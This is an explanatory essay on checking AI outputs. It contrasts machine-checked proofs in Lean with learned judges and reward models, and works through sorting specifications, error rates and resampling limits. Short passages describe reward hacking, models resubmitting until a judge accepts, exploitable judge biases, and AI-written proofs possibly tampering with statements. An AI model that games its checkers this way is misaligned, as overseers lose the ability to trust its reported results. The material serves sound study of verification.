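# Formal verification and learned judgement as ways of checking AI outputs

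## Formal proof checks and learned judges

Large language models now write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems, and they produce more than people can read, so automatic checkers review some of it. A *formal check* applies fixed logical rules to an output, or to a proof about it, to establish that the output satisfies a precisely written statement. Engineers call this formal verification. A *learned judge* is a trained model, usually another language model, that scores, accepts or rejects an output. The word *checker* covers both, along with anything else that accepts or rejects a model's output.

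According to *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), checkers built on language models can handle almost any kind of output but make mistakes and are hard to control, while checkers that run as ordinary programs are reliable but limited in what they can check.

### One sorting program, several checks

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the model returns insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Is the program correct?

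Proving that a program is right requires a written statement of what "right" means, called the *specification*. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual specification for sorting, which is that for every list *l*, the output sort(*l*) is in order and is a permutation of *l*, meaning that it holds the same numbers, each as often as before. Both conditions are necessary. A program that always returns the empty list meets the first, because an empty list is always in order, and a program that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

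*Week 9*, a chapter of a programming course, carries out the whole proof in the formal language Lean. It first proves that inserting a number into an ordered list keeps the list in order, and that no number is lost or duplicated. The empty list needs no sorting. If the program correctly sorts every list of a given length, it follows from these two facts that it also sorts every list one number longer. A proof of a page or two therefore covers infinitely many lists. Software checks each step against the rules of logic, so a user can accept the conclusion without following the argument, as long as the specification matches what the user wanted and the checking software works.

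Most programmers would run some tests instead. The textbook's example runs the program on 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and compares the output with the same numbers in order. Written in a formal language, that test is a small theorem, which the software proves by running the program. The theorem covers only this one list, while a full proof covers every list. A program that ignored its input and always returned 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9 would therefore pass the test.

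Real sorting programs do fail on inputs that their tests don't cover. Tim Peters wrote TimSort for Python in 2002, and it became the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android, on billions of devices. De Gouw and de Boer recount that their group at the Dutch research institute CWI and its partners tried to prove TimSort correct and could not. TimSort looks for stretches of its input that are already in order ("runs") and stores their lengths in a small array. The array can be small because each run is supposed to be longer than the next two together, so a few runs cover even a huge list. But the program enforced this rule only on the last three runs, and earlier runs could still break it. The group used the gap in the proof to build an input with many short runs that overflows the array and crashes the program.

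Checking the last four runs fixes the bug. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) reports a mechanical proof that the repaired version is free of this bug, but not that it meets the full specification of sorting. Even this limited proof took more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual ones. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, by Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, presents a complete proof for a Java version of ips4o, one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms.

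Comparing an output with a known answer is the easiest check when such an answer exists. It works for a request to sort one particular list, which has a single right result, but not for a request to write a sorting program, because many different programs are correct and comparing their text would reject most of them. Short answers can cause a milder version of this problem. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which a simple rule treats as different. A model can make the comparison instead, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses one in both training and evaluation. Such a model is a learned judge, but its task is easier than usual because it is given the right answer.

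A learned judge can also work without a reference answer. It takes the request and the program as input and returns a verdict. Nobody has to write a specification or a test, and the verdict can cover things that are hard to specify, such as whether the code is readable. The judge may catch or miss a program that drops duplicates, and no rule of logic guarantees that its verdict matches what the program does.

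### Two kinds of error

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects one that meets it. Neither property is useful alone, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The meaning of "sound" also varies among researchers. According to a talk at the programming conference SPLASH (2016), those who analyse programs without running them call an analysis sound if it catches all bugs, while those who analyse running programs typically use the word for an analysis that reports only real bugs.

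Where a checker has neither property, the useful figures are two rates:

- false acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- false rejection rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

The chance that an accepted answer is wrong depends on the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates, and also on how often the model being checked is wrong. Suppose a judge has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Given 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, it accepts 855 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, so about 2% of what it accepts is wrong. Given 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, the same judge accepts 95 correct programs and 180 wrong ones, so about 65% of what it accepts is wrong.

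The checks on the sorting program make different kinds of errors. A proof checker is designed to be sound, so it rejects a correct program if the proof is broken or missing. Tests with correct expected outputs never reject a correct program, but they accept any wrong program that sorts the tested lists correctly. Learned judges make both kinds of errors, at rates measured on a sample of outputs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that average performance can hide systematic failures, such as a judge's preference for longer answers. A model that produces exactly the outputs a judge wrongly accepts will pass much more often than the judge's average error rate suggests.

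### Kinds of learned judge

The simplest learned judge is an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tells the model that it is an expert reviewer, gives it the task, some criteria and two candidate solutions, and asks it to score each solution from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct). Judges of this type normally report the single most probable score, which produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. The paper instead averages over all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, and then averages again over repeated runs and several criteria. Two solutions that would both have received a 15 can then receive slightly different scores.

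For open-ended questions the prompt often contains a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. In the set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, take as standard, the judge answers true or false for each criterion separately, and the score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights).

A rubric can omit a requirement, just as a specification can. If "the output is in order" had weight 3 and "the code has comments" weight 1, an uncommented program that outputs numbers in order would score 0.75 even if it lost half of them, because neither criterion checks that all the numbers are kept.

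Developers can also train a model for the purpose. An *outcome reward model* gives a whole answer one number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe: collect pairs of answers in which people or some automatic signal have marked the better one, then adjust the model until its scores *r* predict those choices through the formula

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(*r*₁) ÷ (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

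When a preference-trained reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so an answer with a high score is rated better than the alternatives but may still be wrong. Other outcome reward models are trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, so their scores are closer to estimates of correctness.

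A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, such as each line of a mathematical argument. Its training labels are hard to produce because somebody has to mark every step. V and colleagues describe a common shortcut, in which a language model continues the solution from a given step several times and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right final answer. This proxy gives a good label to a bad step if the model luckily recovers from it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that telling right final answers from wrong ones and finding the faulty step are different abilities that need to be measured separately.

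### Kinds of formal tool

*Proof assistants* such as Lean and Rocq are programs that mechanically check proofs written in a formal language. They can handle nearly any mathematical statement, but a person or a model has to supply the proof.

*Solvers* automate more of the work. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. Given "*x* > 10 and *x* < 7", it proves that no such *x* exists. *Verification and LLMs*, a university lecture on program checking, explains how Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, translates a program and its specification into formulas for such a solver. This kind of checking is unpredictable. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Dafny can fail to verify a correct program for reasons that look arbitrary to the program's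 author.

*Model checkers* go through every state that a mathematical model of a system can reach, looking for one that breaks the specification. They suit circuits and communication protocols, and they struggle when the number of states gets very large. (The "model" here is a description of the system and has nothing to do with language models.)

### Three jobs for a checker

How much a checker's error matters depends on how the verdict is used. A user may use it to decide whether to rely on a single answer. A system may generate many answers and use the checker to select the best. A developer may use the checker's score as the reward in training, which changes the model in whatever direction raises the score.

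How far people can rely on a check depends on how often it misses errors and how often it raises false alarms, and people disagree about which rate to keep low. According to the Communications of the ACM article, missed errors generally do more damage than false alarms. OpenAI's engineers chose to limit false alarms in the learned judge that reviews code changes inside the company and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted missing some real bugs to keep the alarms credible. Both positions make sense, because false alarms do far more harm when people are free to skip the check. Trębacz and colleagues also warn programmers against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

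Picking the best of several answers is less demanding for a checker because it only has to rank them. A judge that scores everything too generously can still rank well. The potential gain is large. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of all the systems on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and found at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks. Their own judge, choosing among candidates, reached 86.5%.

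Trębacz and colleagues let their training-time checks be over-sensitive, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more in training than avoiding false alarms that annoy programmers. They advise against using the same checker for training and for helping programmers. Training also puts a checker under pressure that its other uses may not, because a model can raise its score without doing the task any better, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

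A learned judge's success at one job is weak evidence that it will do well at another. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on a benchmark, then had each pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks. Benchmark scores correlated closely (0.87) with how well the models selected answers. But the link mostly disappeared when they used 17 reward models for training. All the reasonably good ones led to about the same result, and some with top benchmark scores did badly because they derived from a different base model than the model being trained.

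Zhang and colleagues asked judges to score each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models fell in all four settings, yet the models trained on its scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. Their explanation is that training compares several answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from ties, which finer scores make rarer. The gains were small, though, and the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as the training judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls this circular, since a model may have learned to suit that family of judges in particular.

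Researchers often call all these checkers "verifiers". *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four methods that it lists as "verifiers": exact matching for one set of questions, a program that compares mathematical expressions for another, test runs for code, and a language model answering "YES" or "NO" for the rest. The lecture *Verification and LLMs* reserves the term "program verifier" for tools that are sound, which would exclude the language model. Kwok and colleagues instead distinguish a judge, which forms an overall opinion, from a verifier, which confirms correctness through more detailed evaluation, and they count their prompted model as a verifier.

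Comparing formal proof checks with learned judges raises factual questions about what each guarantees, under which conditions, and how often it goes wrong in practice. The remaining dispute is over whether a proof checker's verdict and a model's opinion may both be called "verification", since people use that word to judge how far they can trust a result.

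## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof assistant checks whether a proof object establishes a statement written in the assistant's formal language. Lean, the most widely used proof assistant in AI work, treats the statement as a *type*. Programmers use types to sort values into kinds. The number 7 has the type `Nat` (the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on), and a compiler rejects a program that supplies text where a `Nat` should go. In Lean, "2 + 2 = 4" is also a type, and any expression of that type counts as a proof of it. Lean therefore checks a proof in the same way that a compiler checks that a program never confuses text with numbers.

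### A one-word proof

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own proof checkers, has an example much like this one:

```
def plusOne (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 1

theorem plusOne_is_next (n : Nat) : plusOne n = n.succ := rfl
```

The `def` line defines a function that adds 1 to a number. The theorem states that for every natural number *n*, `plusOne n` equals `n.succ`, the successor of *n* (the next natural number). The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

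People write Lean in a convenient shorthand. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the reference manual, describes how a large program called the elaborator translates this shorthand into a much simpler core language. The result goes to the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that makes the final decision:

1. The kernel checks that the statement is well formed: it really is a statement, its variables all refer to something, and no earlier theorem has the same name.
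2. It works out what the proof object proves. Reflexivity, applied to `plusOne n`, proves `plusOne n = plusOne n`.
3. It compares this with the claim, `plusOne n = n.succ`. The left sides are identical. On the right, it replaces `plusOne` by its definition, which gives `n + 1`, and then applies the definition of addition, which gives `n.succ`.
4. The two statements now match, so the kernel accepts the theorem, and later proofs may use it.

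If the claim had been `plusOne n = n`, step 3 would have ended with `n.succ` on one side and `n` on the other, and the proof would have failed. The kernel never gives *n* a value. It computes with the symbol, so its check covers every natural number. A longer proof object combines many rules and earlier theorems, and the kernel derives what the whole proves from what its parts prove.

*Axioms* are statements accepted without proof, and the kernel checks only that they are well formed. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual shows that if a user declares the statement `False` as an axiom, Lean accepts a one-line proof of 2 = 5. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one allows picking an element from any non-empty type, and one makes related objects equal after a user groups them together. An author can also write `sorry` in place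 of a missing step, which Lean records as an axiom that proves anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that come in through other theorems, so it reveals a hidden `sorry`.

### Why the search needs no trust

Few people write proof objects by hand. They call *tactics*, which are programs that search for a proof, or they ask a language model. Both are complicated and sometimes go wrong. But a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the tactic still has to produce a proof object, and the kernel checks that object from scratch. Factoring is similar. Finding two numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but multiplying 89 by 97 confirms the answer even if someone guessed it.

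Researchers call this design the de Bruijn criterion. The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, describes the same separation: tactics build a proof object step by step, and a small kernel checks it. The *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be right for the verdict to mean what it should, therefore leaves out the search. Dafny has a much larger trusted base, because its users rely on its translation of programs into formulas and on the solver. (The developers of Lean make this point too, about a tool that competes with theirs.)

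A small kernel also lets other people write their own versions of it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of such programs. A user can export a proof from Lean and run several of these checkers on it. A false theorem is unlikely to pass them all unless they share a bug or one proof can exploit different bugs in them. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness.

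### The guarantee and its conditions

A machine-checked proof guarantees that the claim holds in every case the formal statement covers, provided that the logic and axioms are consistent, the kernel is correct and the formal statement matches what people meant.

*Consistent* means that nobody can derive a contradiction. If somebody could, every statement would have a proof, as with 2 = 5 above. There is good reason to believe that Lean's logic is consistent, because mathematicians can interpret it in ordinary set theory. But Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, noted that nobody had yet formalised the proof that this interpretation works. Even a formalised proof would have to assume something that Lean's logic doesn't, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

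Consistent axioms are enough to guarantee only some claims, such as "This program sorts every list correctly." If the program sorted some list incorrectly despite the proof, running it on that list would prove the opposite, and the system would contain a contradiction. For other claims, such as that a number with some property exists, the axioms must also be true. According to the manual's chapter on axioms, they should be both true and consistent.

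The kernel is ordinary software and can contain bugs. In July 2026, a bug let Lean's official kernel accept a proof of `False`. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it was fixed within an hour of the bug report.

People have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, but this can be much easier than checking the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof that fills hundreds of pages. A reader only has to check the statement. Short statements can still be wrong. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem that is false because it doesn't exclude zero. The reader also has to check the definitions a statement relies on, and these can be long. According to the same post, a Lean statement of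 the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's mathematical library. Reading them takes real work, though of a different kind from following a proof.

The guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. The kernel checks it the same way whether a professor, a search program or a language model wrote it, however often that author is wrong. As a model gets worse, a larger share of the outputs a learned judge accepts from it are wrong, but a sound checker accepts no wrong outputs from any model. The guarantee also covers only the proof that was checked, so a model that has produced a thousand valid proofs still needs its next one checked.

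The origin of a proof does matter for how a user should run the check. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes them, and a hostile author could use these to change how a statement reads or to tamper with the computer. The Lean manual puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as malicious ones, and it describes increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
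|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of this theorem and honest bugs in tactics | The meaning of the statement, the authors of imported libraries, and any extra axioms |
| List of axioms | Catches gaps and extra axioms anywhere below the theorem | The meaning of the statement and the honesty of library authors |
| `lean4checker`, which runs stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches code that adds theorems without a check | The meaning of the statement and the absence of a very cunning attacker |
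| `comparator`, which builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with the user's own copy | Catches attempts to alter the statement or attack the user's system | The user's copy of the statement, the isolation, the tool itself, Lean's logic and the kernel |

For any proof that may be malicious, the current Lean manual recommends `comparator`.

### The sorting program, worked in full

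Even a correct verdict can be useless if the specification is too weak. Suppose somebody specifies sorting like this, where *s*[*i*] is the number at position *i* of the list *s*:

∀ *l*. Ordered(sort(*l*))

Ordered(*s*) means: for all positions *i* < *j* in *s*, *s*[*i*] ≤ *s*[*j*]

(∀ means "for every".) This is the half of the usual specification that the empty-list program satisfies, and Lean would rightly accept a proof that it does.

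The repair is to require the same elements as the input:

∀ *l*. Ordered(sort(*l*)) ∧ (∀ *x*. count(*x*, sort(*l*)) = count(*x*, *l*))

Here ∧ means "and", and count(*x*, *l*) is the number of times *x* occurs in *l*. The empty list now fails on the input [3, 1], because it contains 3 zero times instead of once. The condition has to count occurrences because one that only required the same numbers to appear would accept a program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

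For lists of numbers, the repaired specification allows exactly one output per input, but for other data it may allow several. If a program sorts emails by date, two emails from the same day can come out in either order. A user who wants them to stay in their original order has to add that condition to the specification.

Insertion sort meets the repaired specification. In Lean it looks like this, where `y :: ys` is the list that starts with `y` and continues with `ys`:

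```
def ins (a : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [a]
  | y :: ys => if a ≤ y then a :: y :: ys else y :: ins a ys

def isort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | a :: rest => ins a (isort rest)
```

The function `ins` puts a number into an ordered list, and `isort` sorts the rest of the list and then inserts the first number.

To see that no number gets lost, write [*x* = *a*] for 1 if *x* equals *a* and 0 otherwise. Every branch of `ins` keeps all the old numbers and adds *a* once, so count(*x*, ins(*a*, *s*)) = count(*x*, *s*) + [*x* = *a*]. Now assume that `isort` preserves counts for the shorter list *rest*. Then

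count(*x*, isort(*a* :: *rest*))
= count(*x*, isort(*rest*)) + [*x* = *a*]
= count(*x*, *rest*) + [*x* = *a*]
= count(*x*, *a* :: *rest*).

The empty list has the right counts to begin with, so by induction every list does.

`isort` produces an ordered list because it starts from the empty list and only ever applies `ins`, which keeps an ordered list ordered. When `ins` puts *a* into an empty list, the result is a single number, which is in order. If the list starts with *y* and *a* ≤ *y*, then *a* goes in front of *y*, and the result is in order because everything after *y* is at least as large as *y*. Otherwise *y* stays in front and `ins` puts *a* into the rest of the list, *ys*. By induction that shorter result is in order, and none of its numbers is smaller than *y*, because it contains only *a* and the numbers of *ys*.

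### Programs that never finish

A specification also has to settle what happens if a program runs forever. Let *P* be the condition that inputs must meet, and *Q* the relation that must hold between input and output. A program *C* can be correct in two senses:

- *Partial correctness*: ∀ *x*, *y*. if *P*(*x*) holds and *C* halts on *x* with output *y*, then *Q*(*x*, *y*).
- *Total correctness*: ∀ *x*. if *P*(*x*) holds, then *C* halts on *x* with some output *y*, and *Q*(*x*, *y*).

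A program that loops forever on every input is a partially correct sorting program, because it never returns a wrong list. Total correctness rules it out by also requiring the program to finish, but this can be much harder to prove. For example, a program that tries the odd numbers one after another until it finds a perfect one (a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, like 6 = 1 + 2 + 3) is easy to prove partially correct. Proving it totally correct would mean proving that an odd perfect number exists.

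Lean avoids most of this by requiring ordinary functions to halt. The elaborator rewrites a recursive function into a form that always finishes, and Lean rejects the definition if neither the elaborator nor the author can prove that the function halts. For `isort` the proof is automatic because each recursive call works on a shorter list. The theorem about `isort` therefore establishes total correctness. Programmers can mark a function as `partial` to skip the proof of halting, but the kernel then treats the function as a black box, and they can prove very little about its results.

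The same kind of specification works for much larger programs. In February 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved a theorem about the result. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that the proof covers every possible input. In simplified form, the theorem is

∀ *data*, *level*. if *data* fits within the size limit, then decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*.

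The theorem means that users get their files back, which is what most of them care about, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller. It would also hold for a pair of programs that left the data unchanged, much as the empty list passed the weak specification of sorting.

### Vacuous proofs

A theorem of the form "if *A*, then *B*" holds automatically if *A* is never true. Logicians call it *vacuous*. This can happen through a small slip. Suppose somebody wants to specify that a sorted list starts with its smallest number and writes

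∀ *l*, *m*. if *m* is in *l*, and *m* < *x* for every *x* in *l*, then sort(*l*) starts with *m*.

The sign should have been ≤. Since *m* is itself one of the numbers in *l*, the premise requires *m* < *m*, which is impossible. Every program meets this specification, including the one that always returns the empty list, and the proof doesn't need to look at the program at all. The same trick proves anything else:

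```
theorem vacuous (m : Nat) (h : m < m) : 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl m)
```

Here `h` is the premise that *m* is less than itself, `Nat.lt_irrefl m` is a proof that it isn't, and `absurd` derives any conclusion from such a contradiction. The kernel correctly accepts the theorem, which means only that 2 would equal 5 if some number were less than itself.

A vacuous theorem is harder to notice than a false axiom. An added axiom appears in the list of axioms, but an impossible premise is part of the theorem's statement, so the list looks normal. The usual defence is to prove that at least one case satisfies the premise. If the premise used ≤ instead of <, the list [3, 1] and *m* = 1 would satisfy it. This test catches only premises that can never hold. If a specification covered only lists with at most one number, many cases would satisfy the premise, but a program that returns its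 input unchanged would still meet the specification.

### What lies outside the proof

The kernel cannot check whether the specification describes what the user wants. A valid proof that a program puts the smallest number first doesn't help a user who needed the largest first. The specification of sorting also doesn't limit the running time. A totally correct insertion sort can need about *n*²/2 comparisons for *n* numbers, which would take roughly 16 years for a billion numbers at a billion comparisons a second.

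A proof about a program covers its source code, but users run a compiled version on a real machine. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes Mario Carneiro's list of what else they must trust: Lean's compiler, which produces C code, the C compiler, the operating system, the hardware, and even the absence of magnets and cosmic rays. Some of these risks are remote, but *who watches the watchers* found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The bug turned up during about 105 million runs of fuzzing, which here meant feeding odd inputs to the Lean version of zlib to try to make it crash. The proof didn't cover the runtime, so the theorem about zlib was still true.

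### What a rejection means

Given the conditions above, an accepted proof shows that the statement is true. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, because the kernel checks only the proof it receives and doesn't search for another. For example, Lean defines *m* + *n* by recursion on the second number, so *n* + 0 reduces to *n*, and `rfl` proves that they are equal. But 0 + *n* doesn't reduce, because the second number is now an unknown *n*. Lean therefore rejects `rfl` as a proof of 0 + *n* = *n*, although a short induction proves it.

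In harder cases, the search for a proof may fail. This is sometimes unavoidable because, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system that has mechanically checkable axioms and can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable within it. So no sound proof assistant can be complete. A check can also run out of time or memory. According to Lean's manual, people can write code on which the kernel never finishes, but there is no known case of this happening by accident. Users do run into checks that take too long, and they can't tell these apart from checks that would never finish.

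A model's correct solution can also fail the check because somebody wrote the formal statement wrongly. The statement may then be false, in which case no proof of it can pass.

Showing that an output is wrong requires a proof of the opposite. For a sorting program this is often easy, because one list that comes out in the wrong order is enough.

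## What can be guaranteed about a learned judge

Testing a learned judge can support a guarantee, though a narrower one than a proof gives. A good test bounds the judge's average error on answers like those tested.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose testers independently draw 300 wrong answers of the kind the judge will encounter, and the judge rejects them all. A judge with a false acceptance rate of ε would do this with probability (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. That probability is slightly under 5% for ε = 1% and lower for higher rates, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When the judge makes no false acceptances, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of wrong answers tested, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 wrong answers. A single false acceptance among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

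The wrong answers in the test must be independent. Ten rewordings each of 30 wrong answers also make 300, but if the judge treats all rewordings of an answer alike, the test has only 30 cases and the limit is about 10%. The testers must also not have picked the judge for doing well on this test. If they tried 20 prompts and kept one with a clean record, they had 20 chances to get a clean record by luck, so they need about 600 wrong answers to support the limit that 300 would support for a single prompt chosen in advance.

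The bound no longer holds when the kind of answer changes, which can happen when somebody upgrades the model being checked. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks with a few tests each, and used a much larger set of tests to find the wrong ones. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Learned judges have a similar problem. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong mathematical answers passed a fixed threshold more often when they came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold separately for each model, so people can fix this particular fault, but only by measuring again.

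The guarantee also fails when somebody searches for answers that the judge accepts. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is told which step of its reasoning is faulty, replaces that step and resubmits until the judge accepts. Repetition alone can break the guarantee. A judge with a 1% false acceptance rate has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a hundred independent wrong answers. The revised answers also no longer come from the source that the testers sampled, so the 1% rate may not apply to them. Training a model against a judge is the same kind of search on a much larger scale.

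### The chance that an accepted answer is correct

The chance that an accepted answer is correct, which depends partly on how often the model is right, has a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (1 minus the false rejection rate), and *f* the false acceptance rate. Then a share *pt* of all answers is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the total accepted gives

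P(correct, given accepted) = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same formula is easier to use as odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*, and the judge's acceptance multiplies them by *t*/*f*. A judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 9, whatever the model. If one answer in five is correct, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance of being correct. If one in a hundred is correct, odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, or 8%.

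| Share of answers that are correct | Accepted answers correct, *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 100% |

(The table takes *t* = 0.9 throughout.)

On hard problems, where models are rarely right, a judge is useful only if it almost never accepts a wrong answer. If one answer in a hundred is correct, *f* would have to be about 0.009% for 99% of accepted answers to be correct. To show this by testing, the judge would have to reject every one of roughly 33,000 wrong answers.

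### Trying again until the judge accepts

A natural response to a low success rate is to have the model try again until an answer passes. This raises the chance of getting an accepted answer but not the chance that the accepted answer is correct. Write *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* for the chance that the judge accepts any one attempt. If the attempts at a problem are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* passes is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. The first one to pass is correct with the probability worked out above, however many failures came before it. So, as Iyengar writes it,

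P(the user gets a correct answer) = (*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

With *p* = 0.01, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 again, one attempt gives the user a correct accepted answer 0.9% of the time, ten attempts 5.7%, and a hundred attempts 8.3%, which is the limit. In the other 91.7% of cases with a hundred attempts, the user gets a wrong answer that the judge has accepted.

With *f* = 0, the first factor is 1 and the limit disappears. At the same *p* and *t*, 500 attempts then give a correct answer about 99% of the time and never a wrong one. This is why a proof checker works so well with an unreliable model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which first drew attention to the limit, adds that false rejections matter much less here, because the model can produce more attempts. More attempts fail to help only if the model never solves the problem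 or the checker rejects every correct solution the model finds.

False rejections do matter when there is only one attempt. In Iyengar's study, an AI agent that repairs software solved 32.5% of its tasks on a single try. Filtering its repairs through a learned judge cut that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them.

Because of the ceiling, a weak model can't catch up with a strong one through more attempts if the strong model's first try is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o on HumanEval. This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that tests pass more of a strong model's wrong programs (its *f* is higher), because the strong model writes so many more correct programs that a smaller share of what passes is wrong.

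Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does harm. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one that passes as a loss of between 0 and 8, and treated computing time as free. The best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models it could be zero when the loss from a wrong program exceeds the gain from a correct one, so users would do better not to ask the model at all. Extra attempts become harmful because the problems that need many of them tend to be hard. On those problems *p* is low, so an answer that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

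*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of picking the best of several answers assume an accurate checker. The exact formula also doesn't apply to a system that picks the highest-scoring answer, because its accuracy depends on how often the very top scores go to correct answers. Such a system can do better or worse than one that accepts or rejects answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that picking the answer that a combination of judges scored highest gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave about 43%, less than with a single call to a judge.

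### Why ten judges are not ten votes

Another remedy is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, the majority accepts only 2.8%. If all three accept the same wrong answers, the majority still accepts 10%.

Most panels fall somewhere in between, and a formula from survey statistics describes how much they lose. Count a judge's error on an answer as 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that these errors have the same variance *v* for every judge and the same correlation *r* for every pair. The average error of *n* judges then has variance

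(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *m* independent judges the variance would be *v*/*m*. The panel is therefore worth as many independent votes as the *m* that makes the two equal:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

When *r* = 0, *m* equals *n*, and when *r* = 1, *m* is 1. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average *r* of 0.39 among nine language models, so together they are worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average *r* could not raise that above 2.6.

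The formula is an approximation because correlations differ between pairs of judges, though Kohli got almost the same number from a method that doesn't assume equal correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) stress in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the number measures lost independent information. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and it doesn't mean that two or three of the judges could replace the whole panel.

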